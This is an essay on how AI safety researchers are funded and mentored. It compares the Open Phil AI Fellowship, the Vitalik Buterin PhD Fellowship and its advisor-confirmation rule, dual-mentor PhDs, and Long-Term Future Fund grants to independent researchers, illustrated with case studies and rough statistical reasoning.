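Several of the first fellows were already successful. Chris Maddison, a student of Yee Whye Teh and Arnaud Doucet at Oxford, was also a research scientist at DeepMind. He had won a best paper award at a leading machine learning conference in 2014 and was a founding member of the team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals at Go. Noam Brown, a student of Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon, had created Libratus, the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit poker. The other two were Jon Gauthier, who modeled how people learn language at MIT, and Michael Janner, who was about to start at Berkeley and hoped to build machines that solve problems as flexibly as people do.

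At least three of the seven went on to teach at universities. Raghunathan joined the faculty at Carnegie Mellon, Maddison went to Toronto, and Fong went to Princeton as teaching faculty. Brown moved to Meta and later to OpenAI, where he worked on models that reason at length before answering, and Berkenkamp joined Bosch's AI research center. Of these, Raghunathan's continuing work on robustness is the closest to safety research, while Brown is the clearest example of a fellow whose best-known work makes AI more capable.

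Around the end of 2020, an outside reviewer looked through the abstracts of the 2018 fellows' recent papers. In the reviewer's judgment, more than half of the fellows had published nothing relevant to AI safety in 2019 or 2020, and only one had co-authored a highly relevant paper. This was one person's quick check, made less than three years after the awards, when Janner had been a doctoral student for little more than two years. A fellow from the 2020 class replied that safety had motivated all but the first of their dozen or so papers. The fellow suspected that these papers, which were about deep learning, didn't look like safety research to readers used to the alignment forums.

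The two disagreed about what safety research is. Three of the seven 2018 fellows were working on safety when Open Philanthropy chose them if robustness and interpretability count, but perhaps none was if only explicit work on aligning very advanced AI counts. The low count is also weaker evidence against the program than it seems, because Open Philanthropy didn't think of most fellows as safety researchers. It hoped that able people with an interest in AI's long-term effects would form a community and later act on that interest. A fellow who became a professor and took on a safety student ten years later would be a success for the program but would not appear in a count of papers from 2020.

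Also in 2018, Open Philanthropy made a smaller grant with a narrower aim, giving two AI researchers about $159,000 in scholarships over two years. It described this as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". The AI Fellowship's stated criteria were academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term impacts a central focus of research.

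### What the fellows' success can show

The fellowship's effect on its students is very hard to measure because they were selected for excellence. Brown and Maddison had won major awards before they received any of the money, as had Lydia Liu and Max Simchowitz of the 2019 class. Their supervisors and several prize committees had already recognized their talent, and people with records like these tend to get good jobs. Their later careers are evidence that Open Philanthropy could also recognize talented students.

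The same problem affects any count of fellows who went into safety. Open Philanthropy asked applicants about their interest in AI's long-term effects and considered the answers when choosing fellows, so some fellows would have moved toward safety anyway. Comparing them with average PhD students would credit the fellowship for an interest the fellows already had.

A better test would compare the last applicants accepted with the first ones rejected, who should have been about equally strong. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published such a comparison, and the small classes would limit what it could find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of the 20 weakest fellows across all five classes worked on safety five years later, against 6 of the 20 strongest rejected applicants. The difference is 20 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true difference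 in 95% of repeated studies, has a half-width of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.30

so it runs from about −10 to +50 points. The fellowship might have had a large effect, none, or a slightly harmful one.

Interviews could show whether fellows changed their topics because they had their own money, which career counts can't show. The most useful students to interview would be those who wanted to work on safety, had a reluctant supervisor, and had no other fellowship. A student like Maddison, who had a post at DeepMind, or one who was already working with Russell, probably gained less freedom from the award. By 2018 Turner nearly fit this description, but he changed advisors without such a fellowship.

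### The end of the program

The last class in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's list of grants under the program, is that of 2022, for which applications closed on October 29, 2021. Payments continued beyond 2022 because Laidlaw deferred his fellowship until 2023 and the grants were meant to cover up to five years.

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have explained why it stopped adding classes. It may have stopped because the Future of Life Institute had begun funding similar students in 2021. The institute later paused its program, however, and took no applications in fall 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*. Open Philanthropy has also supported people early in their careers through its *Century Fellowship*, which doesn't require applicants to have a specific project in mind but lasts two years, less than half the length of a typical American doctorate.

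## The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship and students with two mentors

The Open Phil AI Fellowship let students choose any topic within AI. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute launched a narrower program, the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, for students working on what the institute calls AI existential safety. This is research on the most likely ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and on how to make one very unlikely. Buterin co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and has donated to the institute.

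Fellows receive tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, according to the Future of Life Institute's *PhD Fellows*. At American, British and Canadian universities they also receive a stipend of $40,000 a year, plus $10,000 a year for research expenses such as travel and computing. The wording of Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* could mean that $40,000 is the limit for tuition, fees and stipend together. The difference matters at private American universities, where tuition alone can exceed $40,000. But the institute's page lists tuition separately, which suggests that the limit applies only to the stipend.

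New PhD students could apply, as could current students without other funding for this kind of research. The institute also reimbursed shortlisted applicants for up to five PhD application fees, which made it cheaper to look for a suitable professor at several universities. One reviewer for the program wrote in *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute AI existential* that most of the applications were outstanding.

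The last round closed on November 21, 2025. The institute has since paused the program to reassess its direction and has given no date for a decision. It has also paused its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship*, which has the same financial terms. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026) acknowledges the Buterin fellowship's support for one of its authors, so at least one earlier award was still supporting research in late 2026.

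Students looking for a replacement will find less money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, open until December 20, 2026, is for students who study cooperation problems involving AI systems. It offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity. This year it does not pay tuition or a living stipend, so fellows must get those from a university, a professor's grant or another fellowship.

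### The advisor's confirmation

To receive a Buterin fellowship, a student needed a place in a PhD program, a project in AI existential safety, and an advisor who would confirm to the institute that they supported this work. *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, a forum post by people who were part of the program, explains that if a student had several advisors, all of them had to confirm, and that a student who changed advisors needed a new confirmation to keep the fellowship.

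The institute made an exception for first-year students, who in some American departments try out several research groups before choosing an advisor. Requiring confirmation from every group's professor would have let a single skeptic block the award, so the institute required only one professor willing to support the work.

The condition prevents a student from taking the money for safety research while telling the advisor that the project is about something else. It also gives each advisor a veto. If a student whose advisor works on alignment adds a statistician as a second advisor to help with experiments, the statistician has to confirm as well, and a refusal would put the whole fellowship at risk. An external mentor doesn't have to sign anything, so a student can more easily bring in a safety researcher from outside the university than a reluctant professor from the same department.

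Current students had to explain how the money would let them either continue safety research that nobody else was funding or switch into safety research. Alex Turner, who wanted to switch in 2018, was the kind of student the institute meant to fund, but he could not have met this condition until he found a new advisor.

The rules for doctoral students don't define an advisor's support, so an advisor can truthfully confirm it without knowing the safety literature or promising to meet the student every week. The confirmation shows that the student has permission, which even a nominal advisor can give. The institute asked more of mentors in its parallel program for postdocs, who had to commit in writing to mentor the fellow, arrange office space and make sure that the local research community welcomed the fellow. Doctoral fellows sent in a yearly progress report of about one page, which is unlikely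 to reveal that an advisor has lost interest.

### How many professors would support exploratory work

In 2024 the mentored research program MATS published *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a report based on 31 interviews with researchers, funders and others in the field. Funders of independent researchers said they preferred proposals in a few established directions to many speculative new ones. In the comments, a critic who was apparently the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objected that this left little room for new ideas. He wanted funders to pay able newcomers to think about the core difficulties of alignment for about three years, without a plan and with little evaluation.

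Ryan Kidd of MATS, who managed the report, replied that this sounded a lot like funding more exploratory PhDs. Kidd quoted Adam Gleave's view that a student with guaranteed funding and a hands-off advisor can work on almost anything for three to five years, long enough to try two or more ambitious agendas. He suggested that funding promised in advance, such as the Buterin fellowship, would reduce the pressure to choose low-risk topics.

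Benson-Tilsen thought the advisor condition was extremely reasonable, perhaps necessary, but also a major problem. Professors get a student they don't have to pay for only if they say yes, which he believed gives them a reason to be dishonest about what they will support. He knew about a dozen of the professors on the institute's list of AI safety researchers at least slightly, and guessed that "maybe 1.5ish" of them would happily support a student doing truly exploratory work.

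The figure is Benson-Tilsen's personal guess, and he said that he could be wrong and asked for more data. The dozen were the professors he knew something about. He later attributed about 0.7 of the 1.5 to David Krueger, so a mistake about Krueger would change the estimate by nearly half. He also doubted that students could find the few suitable professors, since someone reading the institute's list could not tell who they were.

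Another commenter, Joe, agreed with much of the criticism but was slightly more generous. Joe would recommend three or four of the listed professors, provided they agreed from the start to exploratory goals and required few or no publications, and thought about ten more were not obviously terrible choices. Krueger was also near the top of Joe's list, although Joe worried that a student in Krueger's lab would be surrounded by people doing more conventional work. Joe set a high standard for useful research, suggesting that perhaps five or ten of the 213 open problems in one published list had answers that might plausibly lead to progress on the core difficulties.

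Kidd's best reply was that money without supervision has its own problems. Even with far more money to give away, he was not sure he should give promising young researchers one to three years of pay with no questions asked if they lacked good mentors, useful feedback and access to leading models. A PhD with an advisor who only half understands the project may still be better than working alone. Benson-Tilsen's figure also applies only to exploratory work. A professor who would never let a student spend three years rethinking the nature of minds might sincerely support a thesis on detecting deception in language models, which would also qualify for the fellowship. Joe partly accepted this point, saying such PhDs made more sense for a funder who wanted incremental progress and a respectable publication record.

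Benson-Tilsen also doubted that the pressure to publish would help. He quoted Gleave's case for it, from the essay Kidd had linked, and objected that a student looking for a new approach would have to ignore the opinions of advisors and other machine learning researchers. He said no existing journal, conference or group of professors could judge success at the core problems. If he is right, even a professor's honest confirmation may not protect the student for long, because the professor may start asking for papers in the third year.

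Benson-Tilsen proposed that funders tell students explicitly that the money is for finding new approaches, and that academic approval is a separate, optional goal. Joe suggested agreeing on publications in advance, which would make the advisor's promise more specific. A professor might sign a general statement of support without much thought, but would probably hesitate before promising to keep a student who publishes nothing for two years.

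### Dividing the work between two people

A student whose professor can't judge the safety side of a project may find someone elsewhere who can. Tomasz Korbak did this during his doctorate at the University of Sussex. In *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), he thanks his supervisors, Christopher Buckley and Anil Seth, for "space to be confused" and the freedom to find his own path. He calls Ethan Perez, a safety researcher outside Sussex, the most influential person in his development as a researcher. He says Perez spent countless hours discussing experiments with him and taught him to write about them convincingly.

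The university supervisor has to accept the topic, although the idea can come from anyone. Perez had the initial idea for the last of the four papers in Korbak's thesis and acted partly as its research lead. Developers usually train a language model to imitate internet text first, and only later adjust it to produce text that people prefer. The paper tested whether using human preferences from the start would help. Korbak turned the idea into a concrete experiment, wrote the code and ran most of the tests, with help from a coauthor. Using preferences from the start generally worked better than adding them only at the later stage. Korbak came up with the idea for another paper himself, and Perez and Buckley both helped him present it.

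Anyone with time and relevant knowledge can read drafts. Buckley and Perez both commented on the two papers they co-wrote with Korbak. The other two came out of an internship with Hady Elsahar, Germán Kruszewski and Marc Dymetman, who Korbak says taught him the importance of mathematical rigor. Neither university supervisor is an author of those two papers, and Seth is not an author of any of the four. Turner, Prasad Tadepalli and their coauthors thank 29 people by name, including Gleave, Daniel Filan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, for feedback on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019).

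Students often need separate funding for computing. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for a specialized chip, the Buterin fellowship's $10,000 pays for 5,000 hours, or eight chips running for about 26 days. That is enough for many experiments on existing models but not for training a large one. *Hinted Scaling Laws*, which a Buterin fellow co-wrote, acknowledges computing support from a Google program and the Marin Project. A mentor at a company may be able to provide chips or access to a model that the university doesn't have, but the company may then want to review the paper before the student publishes it.

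Money for living costs and salaries can also come from outside the student's university. Korbak thanks the Leverhulme Trust, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund for letting him pursue ideas "without constraints". The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to many individuals for AI safety work, also supported Turner, as did CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that assists university researchers. The National Science Foundation supported Tadepalli.

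The researchers decide authorship among themselves, ideally before they start. In machine learning, the last author is usually the senior researcher who directed the work. Perez is the last author on the paper about early human feedback, with Buckley in the middle, while Buckley is last on the paper that Korbak initiated. A student with two mentors may have to settle who is listed last, which can be awkward if both mentors think they directed the project.

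Both mentors can write reference letters, but each knows different things about the student. For the feedback paper, Perez could say how much Korbak had added to the original idea, while Buckley could compare him with other doctoral students at Sussex. An employer in AI safety would probably care more about Perez's letter. A university hiring committee may also want a letter from the official supervisor, and may wonder why if there isn't one.

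Finally, the university chooses who examines the thesis. British universities generally don't accept examiners who have worked closely with the candidate, so the external mentor who knows the project best usually can't examine it. Korbak's thesis lists what each coauthor did on every paper, so examiners can see what to credit to him. In America, students often have some say in who joins their committee. Turner chose professors who were easy to get along with and seemed receptive to longer-term concerns.

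Another student describes a similar arrangement in the doctoral thesis *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026). The student thanks Matthew Walter for staying on as an advisor after the research moved from robotics to responsible and trustworthy AI, which only partly overlaps with AI safety. Avrim Blum was the other advisor, and the student also had mentors during an internship at Sony AI.

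Thesis acknowledgments are limited evidence of how well having two mentors works. Students write them after finishing, usually while feeling grateful, and those who quit after a mentor let them down don't write any. A few theses also can't show how common the arrangement is.

### Conflicting advice, unfamiliar examiners and absent mentors

A student's two mentors may give conflicting advice. Suppose the external mentor thinks the student's method will fail on more capable models and advises dropping it, while the university supervisor wants to finish the paper because it is nearly ready for a conference. The student needs the supervisor's approval to continue in the program, so will often follow the supervisor's advice, even when the external mentor knows more about the question. A meeting of all three would help, but neither mentor is obliged to organize one.

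Some students will resolve such conflicts by deferring to whoever has the higher status. Turner writes in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* that he first tried to become respected, because other people's feedback was initially a better guide than his own taste. He then spent years worrying about criticism, and when a respected person's comment confused him, he assumed he was at fault. More mentors would not necessarily have ended this habit, and might have given him more people to defer to.

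Examiners from outside the subject may accept a weak argument about why an experiment matters for future systems, because they have never seen the standard objections, or they may ask for months of extra work on a point that safety researchers consider settled. Bringing in an expert before the examination can reduce this risk. In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a former master's student recalls that no one in the school's faculty knew much about AI, so the supervisor insisted on finding an outsider to help assess the work. The student found Ben Bucknall through Mila, the Montreal institute. A less careful supervisor could have approved the work without outside help.

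External mentors may also stop mentoring because they change jobs, lose interest, become too busy or are reassigned by their company to a project they can't discuss. If a university supervisor leaves, the department will normally look for a replacement, but nobody has to replace an external mentor. The student may lose access to the company's models at the same time, perhaps halfway through an experiment that depends on them.

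The Buterin fellowship's rules would not detect this. If a fellow's university advisor moves away, the new advisor has to confirm support for the work, even if the old one rarely discussed it. If the external mentor stops advising, the fellow remains eligible and the payments continue, although the fellow may have lost the only person who could judge whether the research matters for safety. A funder could ask fellows each year who advises them on safety and how often they meet.

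### What a nominal advisor still teaches

A professor with no opinion on AI safety can still teach much of what a doctoral student needs to learn. The computer vision professor in the opening section can ask why the student compared a new method with only one alternative, whether the result holds up when they repeat the experiment, and whether a simpler explanation would fit. Students working alone have to remember to ask these questions themselves, often when they most want a result to be true.

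Academic writing is another skill that carries over. Turner says he used to be bad at writing papers, but by the end of his PhD he had two NeurIPS "spotlights", which go to a small share of accepted papers. Tadepalli was more than a nominal advisor, so he may deserve some of the credit. One reader told Turner that a formal NeurIPS paper had been much more useful than an older, informal essay for explaining to DeepMind researchers why AI agents might seek power. But Turner came to regret spending so long on this research, so he apparently learned to write for machine learning researchers before he was confident about which questions were worth their attention.

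By Korbak's account, he learned method as well as safety from his mentors outside the university. He credits Perez with teaching him about experiments, writing and which problems matter, and his internship mentors with teaching him rigor. He thanks Buckley and Seth mainly for advice, trust and freedom. Students with excellent teachers elsewhere may need little more than that from a supervisor, but those with a nominal advisor and no external mentor have to develop their judgment about safety largely by themselves.

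## Independent researchers on small grants

A student needed a university place and a willing professor to hold a Buterin fellowship. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supported Turner and Korbak during their doctorates, also paid people who had neither. Someone with a plan for AI safety research could apply to the fund and would usually hear back in about a month. A grant could provide enough money to work alone for half a year.

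The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017. Its first two rounds of grants went mostly to established organizations, according to Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). By November 2018, a new team that included Oliver Habryka had taken over and was making more grants, to more speculative projects. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) describes a round of 21 grants worth $875,150. EA Funds, which ran the fund, could not predict its budget very well. Applications had been open for about a month when a donation of about $715,000 arrived unexpectedly, and the managers reopened them for two weeks.

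### Getting a grant

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who received several LTFF grants, needed about a day to write each application. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), he summarizes Habryka's view of what usually got an alignment researcher funded. A few applicants clearly showed in the application itself that they understood the problem and had a real strategy. Others had a reference from someone the managers trusted, or had already posted convincing work online, which Wentworth thought was the most realistic option for newcomers.

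The day of writing came after a lot of preparation. Wentworth guessed that someone with his technical background would need a few months to read the existing work, choose a strategy and post some ideas. That is still much less time than the year or two PhD applicants may spend preparing.

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains how the managers set the amounts. They often offered about 70% of what they estimated the person would earn for similar industry work in the same location, especially if the person had no track record. Someone who could earn $120,000 a year would get about $42,000 for six months. Grantees had to find their own office and health insurance, and Habryka thought that self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more to cover such costs. He supported paying less than industry partly to put off people who wanted a grant because nobody would supervise them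 closely.

The list published by Bergal and colleagues includes about 23 grants that each paid one person for six months of AI safety research or study. The smallest was $4,524, the largest $70,000 and the median about $29,000. The managers usually started from the amount the applicant requested, so some of the small grants probably went to people with savings or low rents.

### Where the money went

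The fund's busiest period on record was from January 2022 to April 2023. The next report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), shows how much harder it then became to get a grant. The acceptance rates in the table depend on whether they include desk rejections, which are applications the managers turned down without a full evaluation.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
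|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Amount paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Accepted, including desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Accepted, excluding desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

Donors had less money for this kind of work from late 2022, so the managers raised their standards. They estimated that the new standards would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. Applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023.

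Far fewer than 327 of the earlier grants went to independent safety researchers. A reader asked for a breakdown by cause in the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* and was told that the fund didn't have a good one. The published list has about 260 entries because some grantees asked for no public report. Roughly 85 of these grants, totaling about $3.8 million, mainly paid individuals or small teams to do technical safety research. Another 35 or so paid for courses, self-study or a move into technical safety. These counts are approximate because many of the one-line summaries mention both research and "upskilling", the fund's word for study.

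The other grants included $401,537 for an AI governance research group, $316,000 for the mentored program MATS, $15,000 for a science fiction or fantasy novel about effective altruism, and $4,000 for research on whether creatine improves thinking. Several went to PhD students.

Some of the roughly 85 research grants also paid for work with a mentor. Max Kaufmann got $45,000 to spend nine months working with the safety researcher Owain Evans and others, and Alan Chan got $12,321 for a four-month research visit with David Krueger. Several more went to people continuing projects they had begun at MATS. The number who worked alone was therefore smaller, but the one-line grant summaries don't give enough detail to count them.

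### What the fund checked

Before making a grant, the managers read the application, looked at earlier work and often asked other researchers for their opinions. They seldom calculated the expected benefits. In the 2023 comments, the same respondent guessed that managers made explicit estimates for 5% to 20% of grants.

Some managers were wary of paying people to work alone. In a note in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), Adam Gleave, then a manager of the fund, said he applied "a fairly high bar" to long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He still supported $60,000 for Adam Shimi to spend a year moving from the theory of distributed computing into alignment. Shimi already had a PhD, was looking for a job at an organization, and got about an hour a week of informal mentoring from the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, twice the minimum that Gleave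 and colleagues later suggested for doctoral students.

The managers looked most closely at a grant's results when the grantee applied again. When Tegan McCaslin asked for a third grant to study how AI might develop, the manager Daniel Eth reviewed the two reports she had written with the first two. One compared the brains of birds and primates, and the other, still a draft, compared biological evolution with machine learning. Eth thought the questions were ambitious and neglected, but that both reports relied on too few data points. She received the third grant, for $80,401.

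Sempere made the only broad outside check, covering 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Six had gone better than expected, five about as expected, three less well than hoped and three badly. Sempere could find very little information about the other six, which accounted for 36% of the money. Depending on how those six turned out, between 48% and 74% of the grants did at least as well as expected.

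Even this range is uncertain. Sempere judged most grants from a brief online search, without contacting the grantees, and later learned that some who seemed to have produced nothing had done unpublished or hard-to-find work. The sample also included YouTube videos and a community center in Moscow, so it can't give a success rate for research. Sempere noticed that people who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better, which suggests that successful grantees had often shown they could do the work before they were funded.

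### John Wentworth

Wentworth fits that pattern. He was already researching theoretical problems and posting about them when he quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018. He spent a year trying different things and got his first grant in late 2019. He never went to graduate school, though he says his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a PhD program.

In 2021 the fund gave him $35,000 to develop tools for testing what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that many of the concepts people use reflect real patterns in the world, which other learning systems would probably discover too. For example, an AI trained on pictures of forests would end up with something like the concept of a tree. If the hypothesis also holds for the things people value, developers might find it much easier to tell an AI what they want.

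Four of the fund's six managers gave the proposal the highest possible score. Hubinger, who wrote the public explanation in EA Funds' report, was excited about the project but would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't been. He thought people who had done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they could follow ideas nobody else liked. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the theory of alignment, also wanted Wentworth to continue.

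Wentworth expected to earn about $90,000 in 2021, and in September 2022 the fund awarded him $180,000 for another year. He recommended independent research to people with broad technical skills who wanted to set their own agenda. He argued that alignment researchers had not yet agreed on how to frame their main problems, so someone who knew an unusual combination of subjects might see something the others had missed. He had taken ideas from systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. He thought newcomers' most common mistake was not knowing what the main obstacles to alignment were or how their work would help with them.

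Wentworth got feedback by publishing most of his work on the online forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where anyone could object. This works less well for an unknown author. He warns that experienced researchers ignore most posts they find unpromising, partly because explaining what is wrong takes a lot of effort. He advises newcomers to message people and ask for feedback. Otherwise, an author who gets no comments can't tell whether the idea was bad, the post was too long or nobody saw it.

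By mid-2022 Wentworth was mentoring others at MATS, though he had never had a doctoral supervisor himself. His advice still comes from someone who succeeded as an independent researcher.

### Richard Möhn

In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Richard Möhn describes his unsuccessful four-year attempt at a career in the field. He began in April 2016, two years after finishing a bachelor's degree in computer science. He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, far from almost everyone else in the field, and for family reasons didn't want to move.

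Möhn began as a research student at the local university, running experiments on what happens when people interrupt a system that learns by trial and error. He also spent a lot of time applying for jobs at alignment organizations. Later he supported himself with part-time work and wrote software he hoped would persuade one of them to hire him. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano then funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. When that money ran out, Möhn applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and a second fund, and both rejected him. The AI Safety Camp, a short program in Toronto, accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to live on while it ran.

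Möhn mainly blames himself. He thought he knew more than most young alignment researchers about making software, writing and working professionally, but less about mathematics, machine learning and how to do research, which turned out to matter more. He also moved from topic to topic, so he started each project from scratch. By 2019 he was studying the basics of machine learning for the third time. He decided that his biggest strategic mistake was trying to produce results and get hired from the beginning instead of spending 2016 to 2018 learning those basics.

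He had some contact with other researchers and organized a remote group for people writing about alignment. But much of the feedback that affected his career came as decisions about jobs and funding. Organizations didn't hire him, Christiano stopped paying him, and two funds turned him down. He could tell from these decisions that his work wasn't good enough yet, but probably not what to do about it.

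When a commenter asked what could have made the difference, Möhn said he would have liked a mentor in early 2016 who was patient, set the structure of the relationship and had time for a weekly video call. A few weeks later he added that this mentor should have told him to stop doing projects and applying for jobs, and to study whatever AI topics he liked for a year or two. This is fairly ordinary advice for a first-year doctoral student, and many supervisors would have given it within a month or so.

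A mentor might not have made Möhn a successful researcher. He found theory hard and preferred building software, because he could tell when software worked. Wentworth also started with a stronger technical education and enjoyed the open-ended work that left Möhn full of doubt. The two cases can't show how much of the difference came from feedback. But a good mentor could have helped Möhn either way, by filling the gaps in his training or by sending him back to software sooner.

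### A year on optimization

A third researcher, a former software engineer, had money and enthusiasm but almost nobody to talk to. *My first year in AI alignment* is their account of 2022, when they moved into full-time alignment research. For the final project of an introductory course, they spent four weeks trying to work out how to define and measure optimization, which is roughly a system's tendency to push the world toward particular outcomes. They made good progress and continued, but by their account the project still needed several more months at the end of the year.

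The researcher had no mentor or research partner and didn't regularly discuss the work with anyone. They got "virtually no feedback" on how to divide their time. When they explained their results, people raised no serious objections, but nobody said the ideas would be useful in their own research. In December the researcher sensibly tested the results by trying to use them to solve other alignment problems. The test was inconclusive, which they counted as evidence against the project, but they still didn't know how much more effort to put in.

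They hadn't necessarily chosen badly. They felt much less confused about optimization than before, and a reader who loved the posts already online replied that a full treatment would be hugely valuable. That encouragement came after a year of work. A supervisor could have asked in March who would use the results and suggested writing a short version to find out.

Attention problems made working alone even harder for the researcher, who paid graduate students the minimum wage to sit alongside and do their own work. The researcher spent about a fifth of that time explaining problems to them. This was a clever way to replace the company most doctoral students have in a shared office, but the hired students weren't there to judge the research.

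### How working alone affects research

Researchers who work alone tend to take longer to find out that an idea is bad. If testing an idea takes six months, as Gleave and colleagues think it easily can, one bad idea can use up a typical grant. Public posts help only if someone reads them carefully, and researchers usually wait to post until they have something to show. Eth advised McCaslin to share unfinished work more widely. He thought the largest danger for long-term independent researchers was drifting from their field's concerns until their work had negligible value, though he saw no sign of this in hers.

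An independent researcher on a small grant also has nobody whose job is to stop a failing project. A company can move an employee to another project, and a supervisor can refuse to support another year. A fund manager usually decides whether to fund the work only at the start and again if the researcher reapplies. In between, the researcher has to weigh months of effort against vague signs of failure, with no colleague to point out that the project has been "nearly finished" for a long time. Supervisors also stop good projects. Hubinger's informal tenure made sense because someone like Wentworth might be right when nearly everyone else was unconvinced.

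Isolation also affects how much attention finished work gets. At an organization, colleagues pass a paper around and mention it to people elsewhere. Eth thought McCaslin's research had received less attention than it deserved because she had no such network. A researcher whose work gets less attention has fewer critics, and probably fewer people who could recommend them for a job or another grant.

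Short grants also discourage projects that look unpromising for the first year, because researchers need something to show when they reapply. The fund took a median of 29 days to respond between January 2022 and April 2023, so someone with a six-month grant had to reapply after about five months to avoid a gap in pay. Wentworth's applications took a day, but Möhn's job applications took up to a week each and badly distracted him from research. Good work didn't guarantee steady funding. In mid-2023 the managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above their own standard, because they were unsure how much money they would have.

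Renewals could make up for some of this. The LTFF paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, which is about as long as some fellowships. But Smith would have had to plan each half-year without knowing whether the grant would be renewed, while a doctoral student with five years of guaranteed funding can have a bad first year and still be paid.

### How many people would have worked alone

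MATS asked the 63 scholars in its winter 2023–24 program what they would most likely have been doing without it. About 15 of them (24%) said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said independent alignment research with one. Another 21% said working at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% said taking classes.

The survey suggests that unsupervised research was a common fallback for people admitted to a program that accepted 15% of its 429 applicants, but it can't show how common such research was in the field as a whole. The scholars answered at the start of the program, describing plans they never had to carry out. Some would have run out of money or taken a job instead, particularly as the LTFF was accepting less than a fifth of applications at the time.

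Bergal and colleagues say that many MATS participants also moved in the other direction, going on to get LTFF grants for independent projects. These participants at least had some recent mentoring when they began working alone, and could probably still ask their old mentors for advice.

### Were the grants a good bet?

Defenders of the grants argue that independent researchers and very small organizations have produced most of the best alignment research. They say organizations get more reliable output from the people they hire, but much of it is worthless or harmful, because companies steer researchers toward making AI more capable and universities steer them toward prestige. They accept that many people who work alone achieve little, but argue that the few who succeed make up for them.

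The best evidence for this in the fund's records is the work of Smith and Hoagy Cunningham on sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into many separate parts in the hope that each corresponds to one recognizable concept. Smith, Cunningham and their colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find parts that people could interpret easily. Anthropic published similar research at around the same time, and Zhang and colleagues believe the company later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported.

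The grants also gave these researchers room to change direction, whereas a supervisor with a grant for a specific project might well have asked them to finish it. The summaries of Smith's two 2022 grants mentioned software tools for alignment researchers and a theory of how training shapes a system's values. Cunningham's $20,000 was for studying how to stop AI systems from hiding information in representations that look interpretable. None of the three summaries mentions sparse autoencoders.

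A senior safety researcher who saw a draft of the report strongly objected to the praise, arguing that Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because its evidence was strong enough for other researchers to build on, while the independent paper left the question open. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, found the objection plausible but not overwhelming and admitted lacking the expertise to settle it. If the critic is right, the independent researchers had a good idea early but tested it less convincingly. One would expect roughly that from people with good research taste and less help with experiments, though Anthropic also had far more computing power.

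The example supports small teams more than working alone, since Smith and Cunningham had coauthors who could criticize each other's work. The defenders also count organizations with three or four people as small independent efforts, and someone in such a group has colleagues every day. Wentworth is a better example of one person successfully following an unusual agenda. The evidence for his success is mostly other researchers' high opinion of him, and some of those researchers decided whether to fund him.

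The main reply is one Ryan Kidd made in the debate about exploratory PhDs, where he expressed doubt about stipends without mentoring or feedback. Möhn's account supports Kidd most directly, because Möhn had nine months of funding and later identified advice that would have changed how he used his time. The 2022 account also supports Kidd on feedback, though its author may still have produced something valuable. Both people chose to write about their difficulties, so their accounts can't show how often such grants fail.

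Some of the fund's managers partly agreed with Kidd. Thomas Larsen recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom to study the inner workings of a small AI system, but encouraged him to also apply to safety organizations, because he thought people were generally more productive there. Jobs at these organizations were scarce, and Larsen thought paying Bloom to work independently would be a great use of the money if he didn't get one. For many applicants, the alternative to working alone was an unrelated job, and a grant could be better than that even if it was worse than a good PhD.

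Even if no information were missing, Sempere's sample of 23 grants would be too small to settle the argument. The defenders expect most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. If one grant in 50 leads to something important, the chance that a sample of 23 includes no such grant is 0.98²³, or about 63%, so Sempere could easily have found no major success even if the defenders were right. A better test would follow several hundred grantees for years and ask researchers who don't know how each person was funded to judge the grantees' best work.

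### The end of the fund

In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced its closure, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that many other funders now support technical safety research and career changes, and that several managers had found other work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants that most excited the fund's outgoing head, including grants to individuals, had also been legally complex. The managers planned to give about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a new Transformative AI Fund.

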